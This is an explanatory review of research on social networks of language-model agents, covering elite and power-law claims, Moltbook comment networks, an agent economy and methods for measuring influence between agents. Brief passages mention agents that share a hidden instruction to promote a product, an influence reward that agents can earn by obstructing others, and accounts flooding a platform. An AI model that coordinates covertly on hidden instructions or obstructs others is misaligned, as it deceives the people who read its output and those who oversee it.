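In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents build a network while answering questions or debating. Preferential attachment means that well-connected members of a network tend to attract more links. The researchers use "glass-ceiling effect" to mean that capable agents stay at the margins while weaker or equally able ones become prominent.

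Each agent held one of five pieces of text needed for an answer, so it had to get the rest from others. A run began with two unconnected agents of each type and lasted 100 steps. Software set up three encounters at each step, and a new agent joined in half of the steps on average. In each encounter, one agent wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate. The other could refuse, or accept and decide how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to grant.

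The software picked candidate partners, and the agents chose only whether to accept them. The software favoured whichever type had already accumulated more communication, but it picked at random within a type, so a well-connected agent had no advantage over others of its type.

This rule can't explain why one type would consistently win, because two types that the agents treated alike would end up equal on average, but it magnifies any preference the agents have. A preference that would shift a type's share of incoming communication by one percentage point with even-handed sampling would eventually shift it by about 2.5 points under the default settings.

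When the types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually came out ahead, as GPT-4.1 did over GPT-4.1-mini. The prompts told each agent which model its partner ran on, so this may reflect the models' reputations rather than the quality of their arguments. Hiding the model names would separate the two explanations.

Assigned roles could outweigh model strength in the ranking. Among agents on the same model, "explainers" ranked above "verifiers", "proponents" above "opponents" and "comprehensive analysts" above "selective analysts". When Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the favoured roles to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the others to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weaker model generally ranked higher.

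Their influence score, however, is a type's outgoing communication divided by its incoming communication, which is not one of the four centralities above. A type can raise this ratio by winning other agents over or by refusing their offers. Since the total sent equals the total received, one type can score above 1 only if the other scores below 1. If explainers send 60 units and receive 40, they score 1.5 and verifiers score 0.67. Explainers are meant to send information and verifiers to receive and check it, so part of the "glass ceiling" may just reflect their different jobs.

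To test the effect on group performance, the researchers froze the finished networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on 50 questions. The share of agents with correct answers rose and the share that hallucinated fell in networks where prominence matched reliability, while the opposite happened where it didn't. False claims also spread further when they started with central agents than with agents at the edge of the network.

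In a further test, weakening communication from the favoured role to the other modestly improved truthfulness when the favoured role was less reliable, but reduced it when the favoured role was more reliable. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a centrality gap alone whether closing it would help.

But every agent in these performance tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests do not show that putting a weaker model at the centre harms a group. They do support the claim that errors spread further when they start at the centre.

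Zhang and Krishnamurthy also cite a few highly connected agents as a sign that their networks are not random. They compared the networks with a random graph in which all agents are present from the start. In their networks, an agent that joined at step 5 had far longer to collect links than one that joined at step 90, so degrees would be unequal even if every encounter and decision were random. Broido and Clauset (2018) argue more generally in *Scale-free networks are rare* that a degree distribution is weak evidence for how a network formed, since several mechanisms can produce the same distribution. A better null model would keep the arrivals and the sampling rule and randomise only the agents' decisions.

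### Do agent societies have elites?

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) makes the boldest claims about inequality among language-model agents. The researchers ran groups of 8 to 512 agents, mostly copies of GPT-4o-mini, on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. The agents communicated over seven layouts, including a chain, a star, a fully connected network and one in which each agent consulted peers selected by reputation. Across about 98,000 runs, the researchers recorded when agents delegated subtasks and when they revised, contradicted or merged one another's claims. They also measured "total cognitive effort", the number of events that followed from one initial claim.

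They conclude that effort concentrates in an elite, and that this concentration grows with group size.

| Agents | Gini coefficient of effort | Share of the most active 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% |

Venkatesh and Cui compare these shares with perfect equality, in which a tenth of the agents do a tenth of the work. Chance alone would produce more inequality than that, because the most active tenth is identified after contributions are counted. If contributions were assigned to agents at random, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.18 with an average of ten contributions per agent and 0.32 with an average of three. Without such a null model, it is unclear how much of the trend arises because group size affects the number of contributions per agent.

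Concentration also depends on the network's layout. With GPT-4o-mini, the top tenth's share was 17% in a chain and 32% in a star, where the researchers had built in a hub. It was also 32% in the fully connected network, which has no built-in hub, so the layout can't account for all of the concentration.

High effort also doesn't show that an agent has power, since one that writes many revisions may be leading the group or doing routine work for it.

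### Testing the power law

Venkatesh and Cui's other main claim is that the sizes of these chains of events follow a truncated power law. In a power law, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α, so with α = 2 an event twice as large is a quarter as likely, at every scale. Very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. A truncated power law multiplies this probability by a factor e^(−x/c), which makes events much larger than the cutoff c very rare.

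*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes the standard procedure for testing whether data follow a power law. Researchers first estimate the exponent α and the value above which the power law begins. They then simulate many datasets from the fitted curve and reject the power law if 10% or fewer of them fit as badly as the real data. Finally, they check whether another heavy-tailed distribution, such as a log-normal, fits better. A roughly straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes is not enough evidence of a power law, because log-normal and exponential data can look straight too.

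Few claims of a power law pass all of these tests. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets and found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies. Broido and Clauset later tested 927 network datasets and found the strongest level of evidence for a power law in 4% of them. Social networks showed at best weak evidence of one.

Venkatesh and Cui found that a truncated power law fit better than a log-normal for all five quantities they measured, with p-values of 0.006 or less. It also fit better than a pure power law, but the truncated version includes the pure one as a special case and so always fits at least as well. Comparing the two therefore requires a modified test. For contradictions, they report a log-likelihood ratio of 0.9 with a p-value of 0.020, whereas the modified test would give a p-value of about 0.18.

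They don't report the simulated goodness-of-fit test, but they give the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Readers can compare this gap with the one that chance would exceed only 5% of the time in a sample of the same size.

| Quantity | Fit starts at | Largest value | Largest ÷ start | Gap from fitted curve | Gap by chance (5% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
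| Delegation | 5 | 118 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Revision | 4 | 74 | 19 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| Contradiction | 4 | 83 | 21 | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Merging | 3 | 33 | 11 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| Total effort | 8 | 1,320 | 165 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

All five gaps are at least six times the limit, so the simulated test would almost certainly reject the curves. The true limits are somewhat higher because events within a run are not independent, but with 98,000 runs the increase is unlikely to close the difference. The curves are still tolerable as approximations, though not as laws, because they are never off by more than about five percentage points.

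The data also cover too narrow a range. A common rule of thumb is that a power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), and only total effort spans that much. Even there, the fitted cutoff is 57, only about seven times the starting value. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, describes truncated power laws as typical of systems too small to show true scale-free behaviour.

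The fitted curve and the reported maximum of 1,320 also can't both describe the same data. With α at 2.22 and a cutoff of 57, the chance that any of the 123,400 values in the tail would be that large is less than one in a million.

The published exponents look odd. Venkatesh and Cui list 64 of them, for four kinds of event, four kinds of task and four layouts. In all 16 combinations of event and task, the exponent is lower than in a chain by exactly 0.16 in a star, 0.10 in a hierarchy and 0.30 in a mesh. Separate fits to noisy data would not agree to the second decimal place, especially as the study's confidence intervals for the pooled data extend 0.04 to 0.08 on either side of the estimate. Venkatesh and Cui also report 411,300 total-effort observations in one table and about 170,000 in another. Until someone recomputes the exponents from the raw logs, they are not a sound basis for comparing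 systems.

The power law describes the sizes of chains of events, not how much each agent contributed, so even a perfect fit would not show that an elite exists. If agents' contributions followed a pure power law with the same exponent of 2.22, the top tenth of agents would do about 66% of the work. In the largest groups, the top tenth did 29%.

### A failed comparison with Enron

Researchers can also compare a simulated population with a real organisation. Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated a company of 100 language-model agents to study how well colleagues detect an insider threat. The agents belonged to four departments and wrote in five chat channels. Before collecting any data, Ferrel committed to making no claims about real organisations unless the simulation's Gini coefficient of communication came within 0.10 of the value for the email network of Enron, the energy company that collapsed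 in 2001.

The simulation scored 0.213 and Enron 0.730, so the check failed by a wide margin, and Ferrel kept to the commitment.

The low score came largely from how the software distributed messages. Each agent's department and seniority determined which channels it could read, and it saw every message in them. As a result, 55.6% of pairs had the maximum of 3,960 message exposures. With more than half of the values at the maximum, the Gini coefficient could hardly be high. An agent whose advice everyone followed would have had as many exposures as an ignored colleague in the same channels.

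The two Gini coefficients use different units, as Ferrel acknowledges. The simulation's coefficient measures how unevenly messages were spread across pairs of agents. Enron's measures how much individual email accounts differed in the number of different recipients they wrote to.

The Gini coefficient of the six-agent star depends heavily on whether it is calculated across agents or pairs, and on which pairs are included. It is 0.33 across the agents and 0.67 across all 15 possible pairs, five of which have a link. It is 0 across only the linked pairs, because each has one link.

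Using the same unit as for Enron, the number of different contacts, would probably have made the failure worse. Ferrel's data contain 4,725 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so almost every agent was exposed to almost every other at some point. The agents' contact counts would therefore have been nearly equal, with a Gini coefficient close to 0.

The same problem can arise wherever software decides who sees what, including on public platforms such as Moltbook. Before treating a score as evidence of power, an evaluator could replace the agents with ones that post at random and keep the same routing rules. If the score hardly changes, it reflects the routing rather than the agents.

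## What have network measures found in live communities of AI agents?

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and people, officially, can only read. It opened in late January 2026 and had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found only about 121,000 that had posted by 9 March. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language-model agent in the background on its owner's computer. Once the owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and follows it, which can involve reading the feed, commenting or posting.

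Anyone can download the posts, comments, vote totals, timestamps and agent profiles. The data don't include the agents' prompts or what they read.

### Three analyses, three conclusions

Three analyses from early 2026 seem to disagree about which agents matter on Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found prominent hubs, but which agents were hubs depended on the centrality measure. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) found a strongly centralised network that breaks up when its hubs are removed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found plenty of activity but no lasting leaders.

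| Analysis | Date | Size | A link from A to B means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Data up to 4 February | 22,021 agents, 448,238 interactions | A commented on B's post or replied to B's comment |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Paper of 19 February | A separate network for each day | A commented on B's post or replied to B that day |
| Sodano and colleagues | Paper of 25 March | 39,924 accounts, 1,540,238 comments | A commented on B's post |

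Separating the comments agents send from those they receive resolves much of the disagreement. In the network of Li, Ma and colleagues, the number of agents an agent addressed correlated only weakly (0.21) with the number that addressed it. The agent SelfOrigin, which ranked seventh by PageRank, received comments from 752 agents and addressed two. Betweenness, which should identify go-betweens, correlated strongly (0.88) with the number of agents addressed, so the apparent go-betweens were largely the agents that addressed the most others.

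These networks are centralised mostly in their outgoing links. In the data of Sodano and colleagues, one account wrote 120,969 comments, or 8% of the total. No account received comments from more than 1,031 others, which is under 3% of the population, so centralisation calculated from incoming links is only about 0.03. PageRank, which also rewards incoming links, shows similarly low concentration. In the ranking by Li, Ma and colleagues, the top agent, eudaemon_0, had about 290 times the average score but only 1.3% of the total, and the top ten together had 7%.

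Even the share of links that agents return depends on what counts as a link. Li, Ma and colleagues found 12.9%, while Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which covers some of the same days, found 1.1%. If A comments on B's post and B replies underneath, the first study counts a returned link, but the second does so only if B comments on one of A's posts. The second study also had only about 12% of the comments from its two-week period, and a returned link looks one-sided if the return comment is missing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% and contrasted it with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for a different kind of link, accounts following each other.

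### Do the same agents stay on top?

Li, Li and Zhou calculated PageRank separately for each day, sorted the agents by score and found the largest gap between consecutive scores. They called every agent above the gap a supernode. No day had more than nine supernodes, and which agents qualified changed from day to day. The top ten agents' share of PageRank also fell sharply after the first few days.

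The number of supernodes is weak evidence because every ranking has a largest gap, which is usually near the top when scores are very unequal. The share fell partly because ten agents make up a smaller part of the population once thousands more have joined. The turnover is better evidence against lasting leadership, but a daily ranking also changes when an agent misses a day or one post attracts many comments. A suitable null model would give each agent a fixed standing and show how much the ranking changes by chance alone.

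This is consistent with the hubs that Li, Ma and colleagues found in a network that pooled all interactions up to 4 February. Such a network can have clear hubs even if a different agent led each day.

Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents changed in response to one another. For each comment, they compared the posts the agent wrote just before it with those it wrote just after, using windows of about 20 posts. If the post it commented on had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post. On average they were no closer, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day. Agents also didn't shift towards writing the kind of post that had earned them the most votes.

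This test looks for lasting changes in what an agent writes about. It would miss an agent that followed another's advice once, and an average could hide a few influential agents. Still, its result is a reason not to treat a large number of comments as influence. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset that follows the platform over time, similarly shows that the busiest accounts were different from those whose posts set off the most activity.

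### What happens when the hubs are removed

Hub removal is a standard way to test how much a network depends on a few members. Sodano and colleagues did it in four steps.

1. Ignore the direction of the links and find the largest group of accounts that are connected to one another by some path. On Moltbook it contained 99.9% of accounts.
2. Rank the accounts, either by how many others they commented on or by how many commented on them.
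3. Delete the top 1% with all their links, and measure the largest connected group that remains.
4. Do the same for 5%, 10% and 20%, and compare the results with deleting equally many accounts at random.

The table gives the size of the largest remaining group as a percentage of its original size.

| Accounts deleted | Commented on the most others | Most commented on | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
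| Top or random 1% | 75% | 98% | 99% |
| Top or random 5% | 59% | 73% | 94% |
| Top or random 10% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Top or random 20% | 15% | 49% | 78% |

Deleting a random 20% of accounts leaves at most 80%, so a result of 78% means almost every remaining account stayed connected. The accounts that commented most widely did more to keep the network connected than those that received the most comments. Deleting the 400 or so widest-ranging commenters cut off another 24% of the population, roughly 9,600 accounts, while deleting the 400 most commented-on accounts cut off only about 1%.

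That makes the fragility less alarming than it sounds. Suppose an automated account comments once on a post by each of 100 newcomers whom nobody else has contacted. Deleting that account leaves all 100 isolated, even though none of them ever replied to it. Many Moltbook accounts have few links, since the median account wrote one comment and at least a quarter wrote none. Because agents find posts through a shared feed, an account counted as cut off in the test could still read everything on the site.

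Sodano and colleagues point out that networks whose members have very unequal numbers of links generally survive random losses but not the loss of their hubs. To find out whether Moltbook is unusually fragile, a researcher could repeat the test on a network in which each account keeps its number of links but has random partners. If that network broke up just as quickly, the unequal numbers of links alone would explain the fragility.

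### Who was behind the posts?

People could easily post as agents in Moltbook's first days. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. According to Ning Li, the database showed that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the exposed system let people post under any agent's name.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, report that nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had exactly one agent. The two figures may cover different agents, because most registered agents never posted. One person could also own several of these X accounts, 71% of which had neither a profile picture nor a description. However, *MoltGraph* found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, who created many of them for maintenance and testing.

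Ning Li tried to estimate human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist every four hours should post at regular intervals, but a person prompting it at odd moments should make them uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, and treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

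These percentages are not reliable estimates of human steering, because agents can post irregularly without human prompting. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than 75% of its check-ins. An agent that posts at a quarter of them would score 0.87 and look doubtful, although nobody had prompted it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest persistent accounts had irregular timing. Yet these accounts typically acted within minutes or even fractions of a second of their previous action, so they were almost certainly automated.

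The main check on the method was a shutdown after the database breach. Li says it lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as support for the method, reasoning that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the shutdown. But Li also says that regular agents needed no reconnecting, to explain their high share in the days after the restart. Owners who reconnected their agents quickly may also have been attentive without writing the agents' posts.

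The shutdown could also have distorted the measure itself. If the 44-hour gap counted as an interval, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for two weeks would score about 1.02 and be classified as human-influenced.

The evidence for bulk posting is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main part of Li's collection, almost all on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports another account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three to four minutes.

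Li, Ma and colleagues describe eudaemon_0, the top agent by PageRank, as a guide that helps other agents find their way around, and suggest that agents become influential by being useful. *Autoreflection* (2026) counted 6,224 comments from eudaemon_0 in eleven days, with 48% of the gaps between them under five seconds. The agent mostly posted about trust between agents, a subject close to the security tool it was building for its user. Other agents may have found it useful, but its prominence could also come from the volume of its comments or from its user's project.

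Moltbook's instructions to agents also shaped their activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the files that agents follow. When a new rule limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. When the site redesigned its checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%, though other events may have contributed. The instructions can also explain why 63% of posts were in one community, "general". It was the only community named in their code examples.

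A hub can therefore come from a script that comments on everything, an owner with something to promote, a line in the checklist or the agents' own choices, and the comment network can look the same in each case. Sodano and colleagues suggest that agent societies may become centralised spontaneously, but public comments can't establish that. Researchers would also need the agents' prompts and a record of when their owners intervened. Some of the findings still matter to a safety evaluator, because a platform that four accounts can flood in a day is vulnerable whoever runs those accounts.

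### Moltbook after its first weeks

All three network analyses date from Moltbook's first two months, when the platform was changing quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of daily active agents peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended on 9 March. That figure overstates how many had left for good, since an agent that posts once a week would often count as silent. But with so many agents inactive, some early hubs may have lost their central position because they stopped posting, rather than because other agents chose to interact with someone else.

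The datasets have kept growing. Zerhoudi and colleagues published one of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity was still very unequal, as in human online communities. A dataset of this size, or one that tracks accounts over time like *MoltGraph*, would allow a better test of whether any agents stay central for months.

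### A network of encrypted agents

The Pilot Protocol is a communication network for AI agents that encrypts their messages, so researchers can see which agents are connected but not what they write. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed a single snapshot of the network's 626 agents from 11 February. Two agents are linked if they have completed a handshake that allows them to communicate. The snapshot contained 1,567 links between different agents, and the largest connected group had 412 agents.

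No agent dominated the network. The best-connected one had 39 links, which gives a centralisation of only about 0.05. But the agents formed tight clusters. On average, 37% of the possible links among an agent's contacts existed, 47 times as many as in a random network of the same size. Calin concludes that the agents organised themselves into a society without anyone designing it.

The clustering may have a simpler explanation. The network assigns addresses in order of registration, and agents with neighbouring addresses often trusted each other. Another 401 links ran from an agent to itself, and Calin acknowledges that a set-up script working through a list of addresses could have created these. If such a script also linked every agent to the two addresses before it and the two after it, half of the possible links among each agent's contacts would exist without any agent having chosen a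 partner. A random network is therefore the wrong baseline, and a better one would preserve the tendency to link to nearby addresses.

Calin, whose company runs the network, reports that most of the agents found and joined it without human direction. The metadata can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish those agents from ones that people deployed by hand. It also doesn't show whether a link ever carried messages, or how often.

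### An economy with 22 agents

AITRAP is a platform where agents earn credits by adding steps of reasoning to shared problems. It launched in October 2026 with 22 seats, each running a different language model. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, measured inequality in the agents' activity scores and found a Gini coefficient of 0.58 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.72).

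The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing 22 agents at random from the real 22, with repeats allowed, recalculating the Gini coefficient, and repeating the process 10,000 times. With so few agents, the result depends heavily on how often the most active ones are drawn. The inequality among these 22 agents is known, so the interval describes what a similar set of agents might have produced. It is wide enough to include both moderate and extreme inequality.

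What is counted matters here as well. The Gini coefficient for the number of contributions was 0.745 (interval 0.57 to 0.84). One agent made 3,533 contributions and had an activity score of 178, while another made eight and scored 7,782. The score seems to depend largely on how often other agents build on a contribution, so it is closer to a measure of attention received than of work done.

Concentration also changed within days. The four highest-scoring agents had 97.2% of the total on 19 October and 49.4% on 25 October. The first figure implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.79. Between those dates, the platform's taxes, rewards and built-in preference for one type of contribution all changed. Lei and Lei don't attribute the fall to any one of these changes, and they didn't archive the snapshots behind either figure. The first author created the platform and made test contributions through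 one of the seats, though the Gini calculation excludes these.

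## How can one agent's influence on another be measured?

Agents may act alike without influencing each other because they share a model or a prompt, or because they change in the same way over time. For example, two learning agents that have never met may both become more cautious over the same thousand rounds because each has learned independently that clashes leave it worse off.

Researchers measure influence either by observing or by intervening. When observing, they check whether one agent's past actions in a finished log help predict another's next action. This works on any log, even from platforms that outsiders can't rerun. When intervening, they change what one agent does or what the other sees. This is hard to do cleanly with hens or people, but a researcher can start an AI agent twice from the same state and change a single message in one of the runs.

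### Transfer entropy

The usual observational measure is transfer entropy. It is the amount by which agent Y's last action reduces the uncertainty about agent X's next action, beyond what X's own last action already reveals:

T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The terms after the vertical bar are what the observer already knows. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

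Suppose Y picks 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin every round. X copies Y's last action half the time and tosses its own coin otherwise. An observer who ignores Y can only guess what X will do next, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. An observer who knows Y's last action can predict X correctly 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from Y to X is the difference, 0.19 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 0, because nothing X does affects Y's coin.

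Transfer entropy has a direction, but it doesn't establish a cause. Suppose a third agent tosses a fair coin each round, and Y copies the result one round later and X two rounds later. Y's last action then predicts X's next one perfectly, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is at its maximum of 1 bit. But if a researcher forced Y to do the opposite, X's actions wouldn't change. Including the third agent's past in the calculation would reduce the transfer entropy to 0, but this is only possible if the log covers that agent.

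In a finite log, transfer entropy is rarely exactly 0 even between unrelated agents, so researchers compare it with its values after shuffling the order of Y's actions. With 200 shuffles, they report a link if no more than nine shuffled versions score as high as the real data. For unrelated agents, this rule should produce a false link in about 5% of tests.

### Learners that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether the 5% holds for agents that are still learning. They trained agents for 12,000 rounds in two games: a social dilemma in which agents choose whether to contribute to a public good, and a coordination game in which agents advance along a corridor and their reward depends on how many arrive together. They then paired learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced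 each other. They tested 2,000 such pairs in each game, 20 from each of 100 replications.

The test was positive for influence in all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and 1,999 of the 2,000 from the coordination game.

The main cause was the training schedule. Reinforcement-learning agents commonly start by acting at random and explore less as they learn. In these runs, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first 7,823 rounds, so every agent's behaviour had a trend.

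A simplified case shows why that can make the test give a false positive. Suppose X and Y decide independently, and each has a 50% chance of cooperating in every round of the first half of a run and never cooperates in the second half. If Y cooperated in the last round, the run must still be in its first half, so X has a 50% chance of cooperating next. If Y didn't, X's chance is only 17%. Y's action helps to predict X's because it indicates which half the run is in. X's own last action already provides part of this information, but Y's adds to it, and the transfer entropy is 0.07 bits. Shuffling Y's actions across the whole run removes this information, so the shuffled scores fall close to 0 and the real score looks significant.

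The solution is to shuffle Y's actions separately within each half. Y still cooperates half the time in the first half and never in the second, so the shuffled versions also score about 0.07 bits and the original score no longer looks unusual. Papadopoulos and Psannis did this with 32 blocks of 375 rounds each. The rate of false links fell to 5.25% in the social dilemma and 5.50% in the coordination game.

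Several obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule left the rate in the social dilemma at 100%, as did adding the actions of one or two other learners to the calculation. Keeping exploration at a constant 2% from the start only reduced the rate to 23.5%, because learning also changes how an agent behaves over time. A trend is enough to cause the problem even without any agents. The test linked all 2,000 pairs of random sequences of 0s and 1s whose frequencies drifted, but only 5.8% of pairs with the same overall frequencies and no drift.

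Two other remedies worked in some settings. One discards the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration is still changing. The other adds the block number to what the observer already knows, so that the calculation compares only rounds from the same part of the run, and also shuffles within blocks. The table gives the rate of false links for each remedy. The second column shows a further control, in which Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners instead of one into each run of the social dilemma.

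| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run | Coordination game, four learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Also condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

No remedy reached 5% in the four-learner social dilemma, probably because learners keep adapting to one another after exploration has settled. Only 43.7% of the agents' action series tested free of drift in the last 4,000 rounds, compared with 95.7% when each run had one learner. But the researchers did not identify the source of the remaining drift, and block shuffling worked with four learners in the coordination game.

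This control matters because most populations of interest contain several learners. An evaluator can measure the test's false positive rate, rather than assume it is 5%, by repeating the run with new seeds and testing pairs of agents from different runs. If the test links 10% of those pairs, linking 10% of pairs within a run is no evidence of influence.

The researchers planted links of known strength to see whether each method could detect them, since a test that never reported a link would also have a low error rate. In a set proportion of rounds, they replaced one agent's action with the other agent's action from the previous round. The table shows how often each method detected the link among 200 pairs from the one-learner social dilemma.

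| Rounds copied | Shuffle across whole run | Discard early rounds | Condition on block | Shuffle within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The original test appears perfectly sensitive, but it reports links just as often when there are none. Block shuffling did best among the methods that work. In the coordination game, it detected 89% of the links at 4% copying, compared with 61% for conditioning. It still missed most of the links at 2% copying, so a negative result doesn't show that two agents are independent.

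Block shuffling is weaker than discarding the early rounds at detecting slow influence. In one experiment, the researchers added agents whose behaviour drifted on a fixed schedule and that ignored everything they observed, so learners could react to them but not affect them. Block shuffling detected the real influence in 43% of pairs and discarding the early rounds in 58%, because shuffling within blocks preserves slow changes and treats them as background. Block shuffling can also produce false links if behaviour drifts quickly. When the researchers made the random sequences drift appreciably within a block, false links rose to almost 32%.

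### Transfer entropy for text

Language-model agents produce messages rather than 0s and 1s, and almost every message is new, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, let a language model supply the probabilities. Their semantic transfer entropy is

STE(Y→X) = average of log₂ p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(X | X⁻, Z⁻)

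where X is one speaker's next message, X⁻ and Y⁻ are the two speakers' earlier messages, and Z⁻ is everything the other participants wrote.

A small model, usually LLaMA 3.2 3B, calculates how probable agent X's next message was, given the conversation so far. It then repeats the calculation with that message blocked from drawing on agent Y's earlier ones. If a word had a probability of 10% without Y's messages and 40% with them, those messages contributed log₂(40/10), or 2 bits. Averaging this over tokens, which are words or word fragments, gives Y's influence on X.

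In 300 human conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the flow from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, and the reverse flow averaged 0.05. Knowing what the persuader had written made each token of the reply about three times as probable on average, while the persuadee's messages barely helped to predict the persuader's.

This does not show that persuaders changed anyone's mind. A question makes the reply easier to predict, and so does a claim that the other person rejects. If agent Y proposed deleting the backups and agent X replied "I disagree that we should delete the backups", X would score highly as a target of Y's influence. Personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower scores, which Goodall and colleagues interpret as weaker predictive coupling, not weaker persuasion. They judged the donation records unsuitable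 for correlating with the measure because so many people left their donation unchanged.

Goodall and colleagues also say that the score can be treated as influence only if the conversation doesn't drift, nothing hidden affects both speakers, and the language model's probabilities are accurate. AI agents will often violate the second condition. For example, if two agents have the same secret instruction to promote a product and the log doesn't include it, one agent's advertisement makes the other's easier to predict, even if neither has read the other's messages.

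### Changing what an agent sees

An experimenter can avoid the problem of hidden causes by setting the input directly, as Barkett did with status labels.

In reinforcement learning, an early measure based on this idea came from Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It uses counterfactuals, which are actions an agent could have taken but didn't. Suppose agent A goes left or right with equal probability. Agent B would go left with a probability of 90% if A went left and 30% if A went right, which averages 60%. If A actually goes left, its influence is the distance between B's actual probabilities and B's average ones. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that distance, gives

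0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.33 bits

If B would do the same whatever A did, the influence is 0, however similar their behaviour looks.

Jaques and colleagues used this number as an extra reward during training, and groups trained with it earned more in total in all three experiments. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets. An agent can therefore score highly by sending a helpful signal or by getting in another agent's way. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later methods that use influence to decide when agents should communicate or what they should explore.

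The score is causal when a researcher gets B's probabilities by feeding both of A's possible actions into B's own network, because this is an intervention on B. In one of the experiments, each agent instead estimated the probabilities with an internal model of the others, learned from their behaviour. A shared trend could then raise the score without any influence, much as it does with transfer entropy.

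*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a simpler measure for language models, called the coupling gain. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 100. The researcher shows an agent a neighbour's opinion, varies that number while keeping everything else fixed, and records the agent's updated opinion. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's updated opinion against the neighbour's opinion. If raising the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 raises the agent's by 15 points, the gain is 15/60, or 0.25. The gain is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it follows the neighbour's opinion completely.

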